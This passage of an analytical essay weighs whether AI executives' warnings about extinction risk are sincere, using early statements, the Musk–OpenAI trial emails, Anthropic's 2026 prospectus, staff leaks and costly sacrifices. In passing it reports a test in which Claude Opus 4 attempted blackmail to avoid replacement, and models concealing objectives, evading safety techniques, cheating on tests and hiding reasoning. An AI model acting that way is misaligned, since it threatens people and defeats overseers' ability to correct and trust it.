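| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | A superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power", and careful preparation might avert disaster (doctoral thesis, 2008) | None that is obvious; he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 |
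| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI would simply follow people to Mars (to Musk, about 2012) | He already ran DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Debated how to prevent a disaster with Yudkowsky and others (October 2013) | He didn't work in technology; he joined OpenAI in 2016 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (August 2014) | He had invested in two AI start-ups; he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded xAI in 2023 |
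| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (February 2015) | He ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups; he co-founded OpenAI that December |

Legg is the clearest case. In 2008 there was no market for general AI, and most academics thought the subject slightly disreputable, so a student who talked about superintelligence was risking his career. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and when it still had no product to advertise, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered virus.

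The evidence that Amodei is sincere is almost as good. Alexander reports that the record of his 2013 debate runs to 62 pages, which suggests he meant what he said. In July 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit without a product, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. He wondered whether they could all be made to cooperate, and said, "My hope is that we can." He asked for much the same thing in September 2026. His concern about a race can't have come from Anthropic's planned share sale, though the sale might affect what he now proposes to do about it.

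The evidence for Hassabis is weaker. His remark about Mars shows that he had thought about the danger by 2012, but he was already running a company by then. He might have worried about AI as early as Legg did, but this remark can't show that.

Musk had invested in two AI start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious, before his 2014 warning. He said he did so to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. These stakes were tiny compared with his stakes in Tesla and SpaceX, so they don't explain his fear well. But defenders who say he had no financial interest in AI are wrong.

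Altman's statement is the hardest to interpret. It came ten months before OpenAI's launch, but only three months before he proposed such a laboratory to Musk, who had already been warning people about AI for months. Musk later alleged in a lawsuit that Altman had exploited his fears to win his support. If Musk is right, Altman had something to gain from the warning before OpenAI existed. An accusation in a lawsuit isn't proof, and Altman could have become concerned by reading the same books as others that year. Still, the useful date for this test is when a person first had something to gain, which can be before their company was founded.

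Altman and Amodei both sounded hopeful at times when the advertising theory predicts they would stress AI's dangers to attract investors. In June 2015, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and needed billions of dollars, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. Amodei published his most hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, the month before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic.

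A cynic could also explain Altman's change of tone by arguing that fear helped OpenAI in 2015, when it needed idealistic researchers and donors, but became a nuisance once it needed customers. This theory is better than "fear sells" because it predicts when he should sound frightened. But it implies that alarm was bad for OpenAI's business by 2024, so the cynic has to explain why Altman returned to the subject in 2026, when OpenAI had even more customers to lose.

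### Choosing a career because of a belief

Some of Anthropic's staff may have joined because they already feared AI, so finding more fear there than elsewhere wouldn't show that the job caused it. This self-selection can also hide the influence of having something to gain.

Equal levels of fear inside and outside AI companies wouldn't show that interest has no effect. Suppose 51 per cent of outside researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, compared with 70 per cent of the people who join a certain company. After joining, they acquire valuable shares and cheerful colleagues, and 19 of every 100 recruits talk themselves out of the fear. The figure for staff would then also be 51 per cent, even though interest had changed many of their minds. The reverse could also happen, with calm recruits becoming alarmed because their employer rewarded alarm.

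Following the same people over time avoids this problem, which is why we can learn more about Amodei from the 2013 debate than from any survey of his staff. But an early statement only shows what someone believed then. Mills thought that people could come to believe what they had only pretended to believe, and people can also gradually stop believing something but keep saying it out of habit. Amodei's statements in 2013, 2017 and 2026 are consistent enough to make this unlikely in his case. It is harder to tell with Altman, whose statements have changed more.

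### Old beliefs and new rules

A man who has feared burglars since childhood opens a lock shop. He believes everything in his leaflets, which describe burglaries in some detail and help him sell locks.

The comparisons can't rule out this kind of marketing. A passage about OpenAI in *Moderate apocalypses*, a MetaFilter discussion, grants that many people at the company believe in the risks, but calls this "immaterial" because the risks serve marketing purposes anyway. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says more bluntly that "the paranoia is the marketing". Emily Bender's version of the distraction theory, summarised in UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere either. All three could be right about what the warnings do for a company even if Legg and Amodei have been afraid for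 well over a decade, and would be wrong only if they added that the companies invented the fear.

If the locksmith asks the council to make everyone buy the type of lock he sells, his childhood fear does not justify the rule. Amodei's early statements are likewise weak evidence of why he supports chip controls. To find out, an analyst has to apply the test again, this time to the policy, by checking whether people with nothing to gain from it also support it.

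In 2024, researchers were divided on a general slowdown. When AI Impacts asked them what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the existing pace. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72 per cent wanted to increase. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The questions were different, though, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved.

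Hinton and Bengio, who have no company like Anthropic to protect, both signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. Amodei puts the danger about as high as Hinton does, but asks for something milder that would let Anthropic keep training models. We would expect this if his interest had little effect on his fear and more on his choice of remedy. We would also expect it if he sincerely thinks a ban would fail, and in 2024 many researchers with nothing to sell didn't want even a slowdown. Surveying those researchers about licences and chip controls would test the capture theory better than another survey about extinction.

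## Comparing public statements with private, sworn and investor statements

Surveys can show that many researchers share Amodei's fear, but not whether he says the same things in private. To find that out, an analyst has to compare what people tell the public with what they tell colleagues, courts and investors. Researchers have done this for oil and tobacco companies. Critics of AI companies often cite those cases, but an AI company's internal papers would have to show something quite different to prove the critics right.

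### ExxonMobil and the tobacco companies

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard compared 187 documents dating from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid articles that ran in the *New York Times*. ExxonMobil had told its critics to read the documents and make up their own minds.

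Supran and Oreskes asked the same questions of every document, such as whether it accepted that global warming was real and caused by people, expressed doubt, did both or took no position. They also allowed for doubts that were reasonable at the time. Eighty per cent of the internal papers and 83 per cent of the peer-reviewed articles accepted human-caused warming. Only 12 per cent of the advertorials did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. In 1997, for example, Mobil told newspaper readers that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action".

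Most of the internal papers were older than the advertorials, which makes the gap between them look worse. The evidence for warming grew stronger over those years, so honest doubt should have faded.

ExxonMobil's one good objection was that many of the advertorials were Mobil's while most of the internal papers were Exxon's, and the two were separate companies until 1999. A contradiction between one company's advertisements and another's internal papers doesn't show that either was hypocritical. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 with a larger set of advertisements, and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public. The study is good evidence that the company misled people, but weaker evidence that any particular employee was lying, because the person who wrote an advertisement may never have read the scientists' reports.

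The tobacco papers come closer to showing that particular people lied. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Different people made the two statements, 31 years apart, so one of the executives might conceivably have believed what he said. But in 2006, after a long trial, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the big cigarette companies had defrauded the public for decades.

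### Which way the gap would have to run

Exxon's scientists and Brown & Williamson's lawyer were worried in private while their companies reassured the public. If Anthropic's warnings are a sales trick, we should expect the opposite pattern, with staff who are calm in private. Private alarm among them would count against the theory that Anthropic invented the danger, though it might support a different accusation, that the company is hiding how bad things are.

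The same test works for the other groups, with different papers.

| Group | Papers to look for | A gap that would support a cynical reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers who warn | Emails between founders, board minutes, emergency plans | They tell each other that the danger is remote but the warnings are useful |
| AI developers who reassure | Safety tests, incident reports | They have seen dangers that they deny in public |
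| Pause advocates | Letters to donors, private forecasts | They think extinction very unlikely, or choose their demands to suit a funder |
| AI sceptics | Pitches to investors, emails to employers | They expect the progress that they rule out in public |

A public statement can be compared with a private, sworn or investor statement only if both address the same claim at about the same time. LeCun would not contradict himself by telling investors that AMI Labs will build human-level machines and telling a public audience that LLMs will never reach human level, because the two statements are about different machines. But telling investors that AMI needed their money quickly because LLMs were about to reach human level first would contradict his public claim.

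We know far more about what AI developers write in private than about what their critics write, because lawsuits and share sales lead companies to disclose documents. In 2025 OpenAI used its court case with Musk to demand documents from several non-profits that had criticised it, and the non-profits accused it of intimidation. The lack of published damaging emails from MIRI or LeCun is little evidence that they are more honest than Altman, because nobody has searched their inboxes.

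### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever, and that Musk sued because he couldn't control it. The trial in Oakland, California, ran for three weeks in April and May 2026. The lawsuit made a good deal of private writing public, and OpenAI published more in its defence.

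One email shows a gap between a public reason and a private one. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI released the email to show that Musk had agreed, but it also shows that openness was partly a way to hire people.

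By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, because they needed much more money than donors would give. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares and the job of chief executive. Sutskever, writing partly on Brockman's behalf, told both Musk and Altman that he was worried about their motives. He told Musk that the negotiation had shown "that absolute control is extremely important to you". He told Altman, "Your stated reasons have changed," and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the non-profit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure.

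At the trial, Altman testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". The 2017 email supports him to some extent, since Sutskever wrote that the company existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so Altman didn't invent this reason for the jury. But the email expresses Sutskever's own concern, and after nearly two years of working with Altman, Sutskever still couldn't tell what was driving him. Journalists who have met Altman only a couple of times should probably be cautious about judging his motives.

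Brockman's diary attracted the most attention. In 2017, when OpenAI publicly described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", he asked himself what would "take me to $1B". He also worried about assuring Musk that they were committed to the non-profit. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he wrote. (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) Elsewhere he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk.

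Musk's lawyers presented these lines as proof that Brockman planned to deceive Musk and get rich. OpenAI answered that the lawyers had cut the lines from a longer passage in which Brockman was arguing with himself about Musk's demand for control, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI is now worth about $30 billion.

I think the diary is good evidence that money mattered to Brockman in 2017, but not that it was all he cared about. If he had only wanted a billion dollars, he would have had no reason to write privately that getting it a certain way would be wrong. He seems to have had mixed motives. The entry doesn't show that he later acted on this scruple, though, and Musk's side could fairly say he knew that what he was doing was wrong.

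The exhibits are also a very unrepresentative sample, because OpenAI's lawyers and the opposing lawyers each chose what to show. Suppose the founders of a sincere company and the founders of a cynical one each write 100,000 messages. One in a thousand sounds greedy at the sincere company, and one in a hundred at the cynical one. Opposing lawyers would have 100 embarrassing messages to choose from at the sincere company and 1,000 at the cynical one. If they show the jury the worst 30 from each, the two companies will look much the same. Supran and Oreskes avoided this problem by counting the documents that didn't help their case as well as those that did. Nobody has done that for OpenAI.

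Private writing can also be a performance. In May 2015 Altman told Musk by email that it was probably impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This fits what Altman was saying in public. But he was also trying to interest Musk, who was rich and known to be afraid of Google's AI, so the email is weaker evidence of Altman's motives than one to someone he had no reason to persuade. A diary isn't written to persuade such a reader, but people do flatter themselves in diaries and try out ideas they would never act on.

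Sworn testimony is good evidence about dates and sums of money, because lying under oath is a crime and a lawyer can use old emails to contradict a witness. It is weaker evidence about motives. Prosecutors could hardly prove that Altman had lied about what he felt in 2015, so his general honesty matters more. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), several witnesses said there had been concerns about his truthfulness, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Both were on the board that dismissed him in 2023 and lost their seats when he returned, so they know more than most people but also have reason to resent him.

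The trial revealed less about whether the founders sincerely feared AI, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers.

It also did not settle the argument about the non-profit. On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims as "untimely". As Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint. No court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, so people are wrong to cite the verdict as proof that it didn't. Musk said he would appeal.

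### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the risks take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that resist being shut down, and an accident that might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

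Companies have a strong reason to warn investors about everything, so this disclosure may be less of an admission than it looks, even though it seems like the reverse of the tobacco executives' testimony. Under American law, someone who buys newly issued shares and loses money can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact, and usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Nobody can sue over a listed danger that never arrived. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

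So the warning is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders believe it. Suppose 95 per cent of AI companies whose leaders feared extinction would include such a warning, as would 90 per cent of those whose leaders privately thought the idea silly. Companies with fearful leaders would then be only 1.06 times as likely to include it. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies, because Amodei had already published his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, and a lawyer would not have let him leave the subject out.

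The same caution applies to Huang. Nvidia warns in its annual reports that irresponsible use of AI could harm the company's reputation and finances. This does not prove that he secretly agrees with Amodei.

A softened warning can tell us more. A company that uses milder words for investors than its leaders use elsewhere gives up some legal protection, so it probably has another reason to soften them. Anthropic had an obvious reason. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks.

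Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks Anthropic did soften its message about AI risk. He says the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission but also "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

The wording supports him on extinction. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that, in the filing, concerns about catastrophic risk have been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders such as regulators and others in the industry. Those worried inside Anthropic include its chief executive and Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on *alignment*, or getting AI to do what people intend, but an investor could easily take the filing to mean that a few employees are nervous. In September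 Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade, according to The State of AI, a news site. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) also reported that an Anthropic employee had put the odds above 10 per cent, and wondered how the company's lawyers would tell investors this. They wrote that AI "could" pose the risk, particularly under certain conditions, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) lists as misuse, replication, use as a weapon, or a high degree of autonomy.

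Another example is blackmail, which IBTimes UK says Anthropic presents as something advanced future systems might do, without claiming that Claude does it now. But in May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often attempted blackmail in a test. The model was working for a fictional company, read that an engineer was about to replace it, and threatened to reveal his affair. "Might" is defensible because the test was artificial, but an investor who read only the passage IBTimes UK describes would have learned less than someone who had read Anthropic's safety report.

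Zvi's complaint that the filing mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem is harder to accept. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several alarming passages from the filing. In them, Anthropic admits that its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". This admission is awkward for a company that sells itself on safety, and it is specific enough for outside experts to check, so I'd give it more weight than the sentence about humanity.

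The mild wording also has innocent explanations. A company issues a prospectus on behalf of all its directors, some of whom may not share Amodei's estimate, and lawyers dislike figures that nobody can substantiate. Hinton calls such estimates gut feeling, which would be weak support in court. Some of the odd wording is also conventional in a prospectus. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that failing to manage AI's risks could harm its brand and operating results. Risk factors are supposed to explain what could happen to investors' money, even if that focus sounds callous next to the end of humanity.

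If Zvi is right, though, the prospectus counts somewhat against the advertising theory. Serazio and Ng suggest that talk of extinction impresses investors, and a prospectus is written only for investors. On that theory, Anthropic should have emphasised the subject, but it gave it a few careful sentences. A defender of the theory could reply that the company didn't need to say more because newspapers would print the word "existential" for free, as they did. This is possible, but then the theory predicts warnings whether they are prominent or restrained.

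The prospectus also differs from Amodei's essays on how fast Anthropic should go. In September he called for the industry to slow down, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) sets that call beside the company's enormous spending plans. Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, that its main plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The two documents don't contradict each other, because Amodei asked only for a collective slowdown. But someone who had read only the essay would be surprised by how much the business depends on speed.

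### Later versions, and the sale

A prospectus goes through many drafts, and analysts can compare them much as Supran and Oreskes compared papers and advertisements. Anthropic first sent its draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on 1 June. It made five more confidential versions before the public one, according to *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) in The National Law Review. *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that companies often change their wording because SEC staff have asked for clearer or fuller risks, though managers make some changes on their own initiative. The SEC normally publishes its letters some weeks after finishing a review, and anyone who wants to know why a warning became stronger or weaker should read them before guessing at a motive.

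On 2 November Anthropic amended the public filing, adding its latest financial results and text on AI safety, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If the safety text makes the warnings more specific, it counts a little against Zvi's reading, unless the SEC asked for it. The company set a price range on 10 November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The 93 pages of risks evidently deterred few buyers. The shares were priced at $83, above the planned range, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

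That day Amodei published a message in a very different tone. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promises to pace how Anthropic trains and releases its models, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, and that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He made this promise after investors had committed their money. It binds him less than a statement in the prospectus would, because American courts usually treat such broad assurances as talk that no sensible investor relies on. It is still useful because it is public, and shareholders can cite it if he breaks it.

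### What staff say when nobody names them

A prospectus that describes the dangers of AI mildly is consistent with two opposite suspicions about Anthropic. The company may exaggerate the danger to the public and stop where exaggeration could cost it money, or it may believe the stronger version and understate it to investors. We can only tell these apart by finding out what people inside the company think.

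On 24 November, five days after the shares began trading, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models might be too dangerous to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried that training rewards teach advanced models to cheat on tests, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds that several employees feared their executives were out of touch with the risks and would put profit first.

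As at ExxonMobil, there was more alarm inside the company than outside it. Employees talking anonymously complained that their bosses weren't worried enough. If the warnings were a marketing idea, we would expect those employees to dismiss them.

They also had money to lose. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's ordinary employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, but most existing shareholders could not sell freely for up to 180 days, so an employee who frightened investors that week put his own savings at risk. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price before trading opened on the day the report appeared, although other news may have caused the fall.

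The Axios report can't show how common these fears are. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so two dozen people would be less than half a per cent of its staff even if they all worked there, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Axios described its sources as familiar with internal discussions, which might include former employees. Because they were anonymous, none of them spoke to become famous, but readers can't check who had a grudge or hoped to win an argument at work by taking it to the press.

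Similar reports began before the share sale. In TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, from March 2024, the consultancy Gladstone AI described private worries among staff at leading AI companies, having spoken to more than 200 experts for a study the State Department commissioned. In August 2026 a source told Axios that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). These accounts may draw on some of the same people, so they may not be fully independent, but a sales campaign for Anthropic's shares can't explain what people were saying in private in 2024.

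The sources disagree about who is most worried. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint about executives from Axios's sources, unless he meant senior scientists and they meant the people who run the business. Both companies told Axios that safety could slow their releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

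On this evidence, Anthropic looks more like a company that plays down a real fear when addressing investors than one that promotes a fear it doesn't have. The best test would be the emails its managers and lawyers exchanged while drafting the sentence about existential risk. If the shares ever fall sharply, shareholders will probably sue, and those emails will be among the first things their lawyers ask for.

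## Checking what people gave up and whether they kept their word

Sacrifices are easier to observe than private emails, which become public only through a court or a leak and may have been written with an audience in mind. An engineer who gives up her shares, or a company that loses a contract over a principle, sacrifices something that someone who was only pretending would usually rather keep. Promises allow a similar check, because anyone can see whether a company still keeps its word when doing so means giving something up.

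### When a sacrifice reveals a belief

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can reveal something that nobody can observe directly. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. A degree can tell them, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find studying so hard that the degree isn't worth it to them. The same reasoning applies to beliefs. An act separates believers from pretenders when

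value to a pretender < cost < value to a believer.

Suppose a researcher gives up $2 million of shares so that she can criticise her employer. If she thinks the company is dangerous, speaking freely may be worth more than that to her. Someone who only pretends to think so, and expects to make $1 million from the publicity, will keep his shares, so her sacrifice distinguishes her from him. If he expects to make $3 million, he will give up his shares too, and the sacrifice will no longer distinguish them.

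The size of a sacrifice therefore matters less than what someone faking the motive could hope to get back. The loss the person expected when deciding also matters, since someone who expected to lose everything may have been lucky.

A sacrifice can be strong evidence of sincerity even when its absence is only weak evidence of pretence, because many sincere people may not make it either. Suppose 30 per cent of believers would give up the shares, compared with 3 per cent of pretenders. A believer is then ten times as likely as a pretender to give them up. But 70 per cent of believers and 97 per cent of pretenders would keep them, so a pretender is only about 1.4 times as likely as a believer to keep them.

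A statement can be informative even if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how informative it can be depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align. Suppose the danger of a new model is a number from 0 to 100, every number is equally likely, and only the company knows it. The regulator wants its rules to be as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate the danger by 10 points. The regulator therefore can't believe exact figures, but it can believe a company that reports only whether the danger is above or below 70.

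Suppose the regulator sets strictness at 85 when it hears "above" and at 35 when it hears "below". A company whose model has a danger of 80 wants a strictness of 70, which is closer to 85, so it truthfully says "above". A company at 60 wants 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "below". If companies wanted the rules at least 25 points looser, even this rough message would be useless. A vague statement may therefore be the most precise one an honest company can credibly make.

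### What individuals gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen it, forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison). People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

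Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The *New York Times* later valued them at roughly $1.7 million. He wrote on a web forum that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

In the end he kept the shares. According to Getahun, after Piper's report appeared in Vox that May, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI then dropped the clause. Vox later published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power, though he may have signed them without reading closely.

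So people who say that Kokotajlo gave up a fortune are wrong about the outcome, but they are right about the decision, because he made it when he expected to lose the money. He was little known then, and a pretender would have been foolish to count on earning $1.7 million as a critic of OpenAI. His refusal is strong evidence that he distrusted the company. It is weaker evidence about how likely he thought extinction was, since someone could distrust OpenAI for many other reasons. (Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares vested, also gave up money.)

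The agreement also makes other former employees' silence hard to interpret. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, answered "no comment" when asked why. Under such a contract, people would have kept quiet whether they left out of fear or boredom, so a critic can't cite their silence as evidence that they were content.

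Geoffrey Hinton gave up less than people tend to assume. He was 75 when he left Google in 2023, he had sold a start-up to the company for $44 million ten years earlier, and he gave his age as one of his reasons. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, and added that Google had acted responsibly. A rich man near retirement could have resigned just as easily without believing AI was dangerous. His departure matters mainly because he no longer had an employer to please. Telling the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work was probably a greater sacrifice than giving up his salary.

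Some activists have risked their health. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi did the same for about a week outside Google DeepMind's in London. Neither company met their demands. Hardly anyone would go on hunger strike to earn a salary, so the strikes are strong evidence against the theory that pause advocates are only serving their funders. They are weaker evidence against the theory that pause advocates want attention or their friends' admiration, because some people will risk their health for those.

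Sceptics have few opportunities to give something up for their views, because nobody expects them to resign, but they can bet money on their predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and Musk didn't take it. In December 2024 Marcus agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if, by the end of 2027, AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

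The odds show how much the bet reveals. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, Marcus comes out ahead on average when

2,000*p* < 20,000(1 − *p*),

or when *p* is below about 91 per cent. His side of the bet therefore shows only that he thinks success isn't nearly certain, which most people would agree with. Brundage's side shows much more confidence, unless he wanted the publicity or didn't mind giving the money away.

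Pause advocates have placed small bets as well. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist who proposed the ideological Turing test, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Neither Yudkowsky nor Marcus has staked enough money for losing it to matter much. Losing would hurt their reputations more, but people with loyal audiences can often explain away a lost bet.

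### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all but mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes a meeting in late February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use emergency powers to declare the company essential to national security or to label it a "supply chain risk".

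Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he began by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, and said Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He objected to two uses of Claude, not to military work in general. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

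In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Another executive expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million a year from defence contracts. A third said that one partner had switched to a rival's model for a government project, eliminating more than $100 million in expected sales, and that over 100 business customers had written in alarm.

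Those executives were asking a judge for urgent protection, which required them to show serious harm, so they had a strong reason to choose high figures. They were also estimating the cost of the government's whole response. The Pentagon contract itself was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

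The refusal also brought in customers. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States within two days. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day were signing up, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI faced a backlash for agreeing to replace Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent on one day, and Fortune (2026) noted that users accused the company of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's stand before signing the deal. Altman said OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

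Anthropic probably didn't give up a $200 million customer for the publicity it got. On 26 February, Amodei knew what Hegseth had threatened, but he couldn't have known that Claude would top the charts. If publicity was the aim, he must have expected it to be worth more than the contract and the risk of being blacklisted. A better commercial explanation is that Anthropic depends on engineers who joined because of its principles and might have left if it had given in, so its motives were quite likely mixed.

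The lawsuits provided some evidence about Anthropic's sincerity, though the judges were ruling on the government's conduct. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling 2–1 on a separate order, let the Pentagon keep excluding the company. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority pointed out that Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The court treated this as a reason for the Pentagon to worry. The training also suggests that Anthropic meant its limits seriously, since a company that wanted only the credit could have written them into a policy without changing the model.

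All of this evidence concerns two uses of AI. Someone could object to autonomous weapons and still dismiss the idea of extinction, so the refusal supports Amodei's warnings about catastrophe only indirectly, by suggesting that he will give something up for a principle.

### OpenAI's pauses

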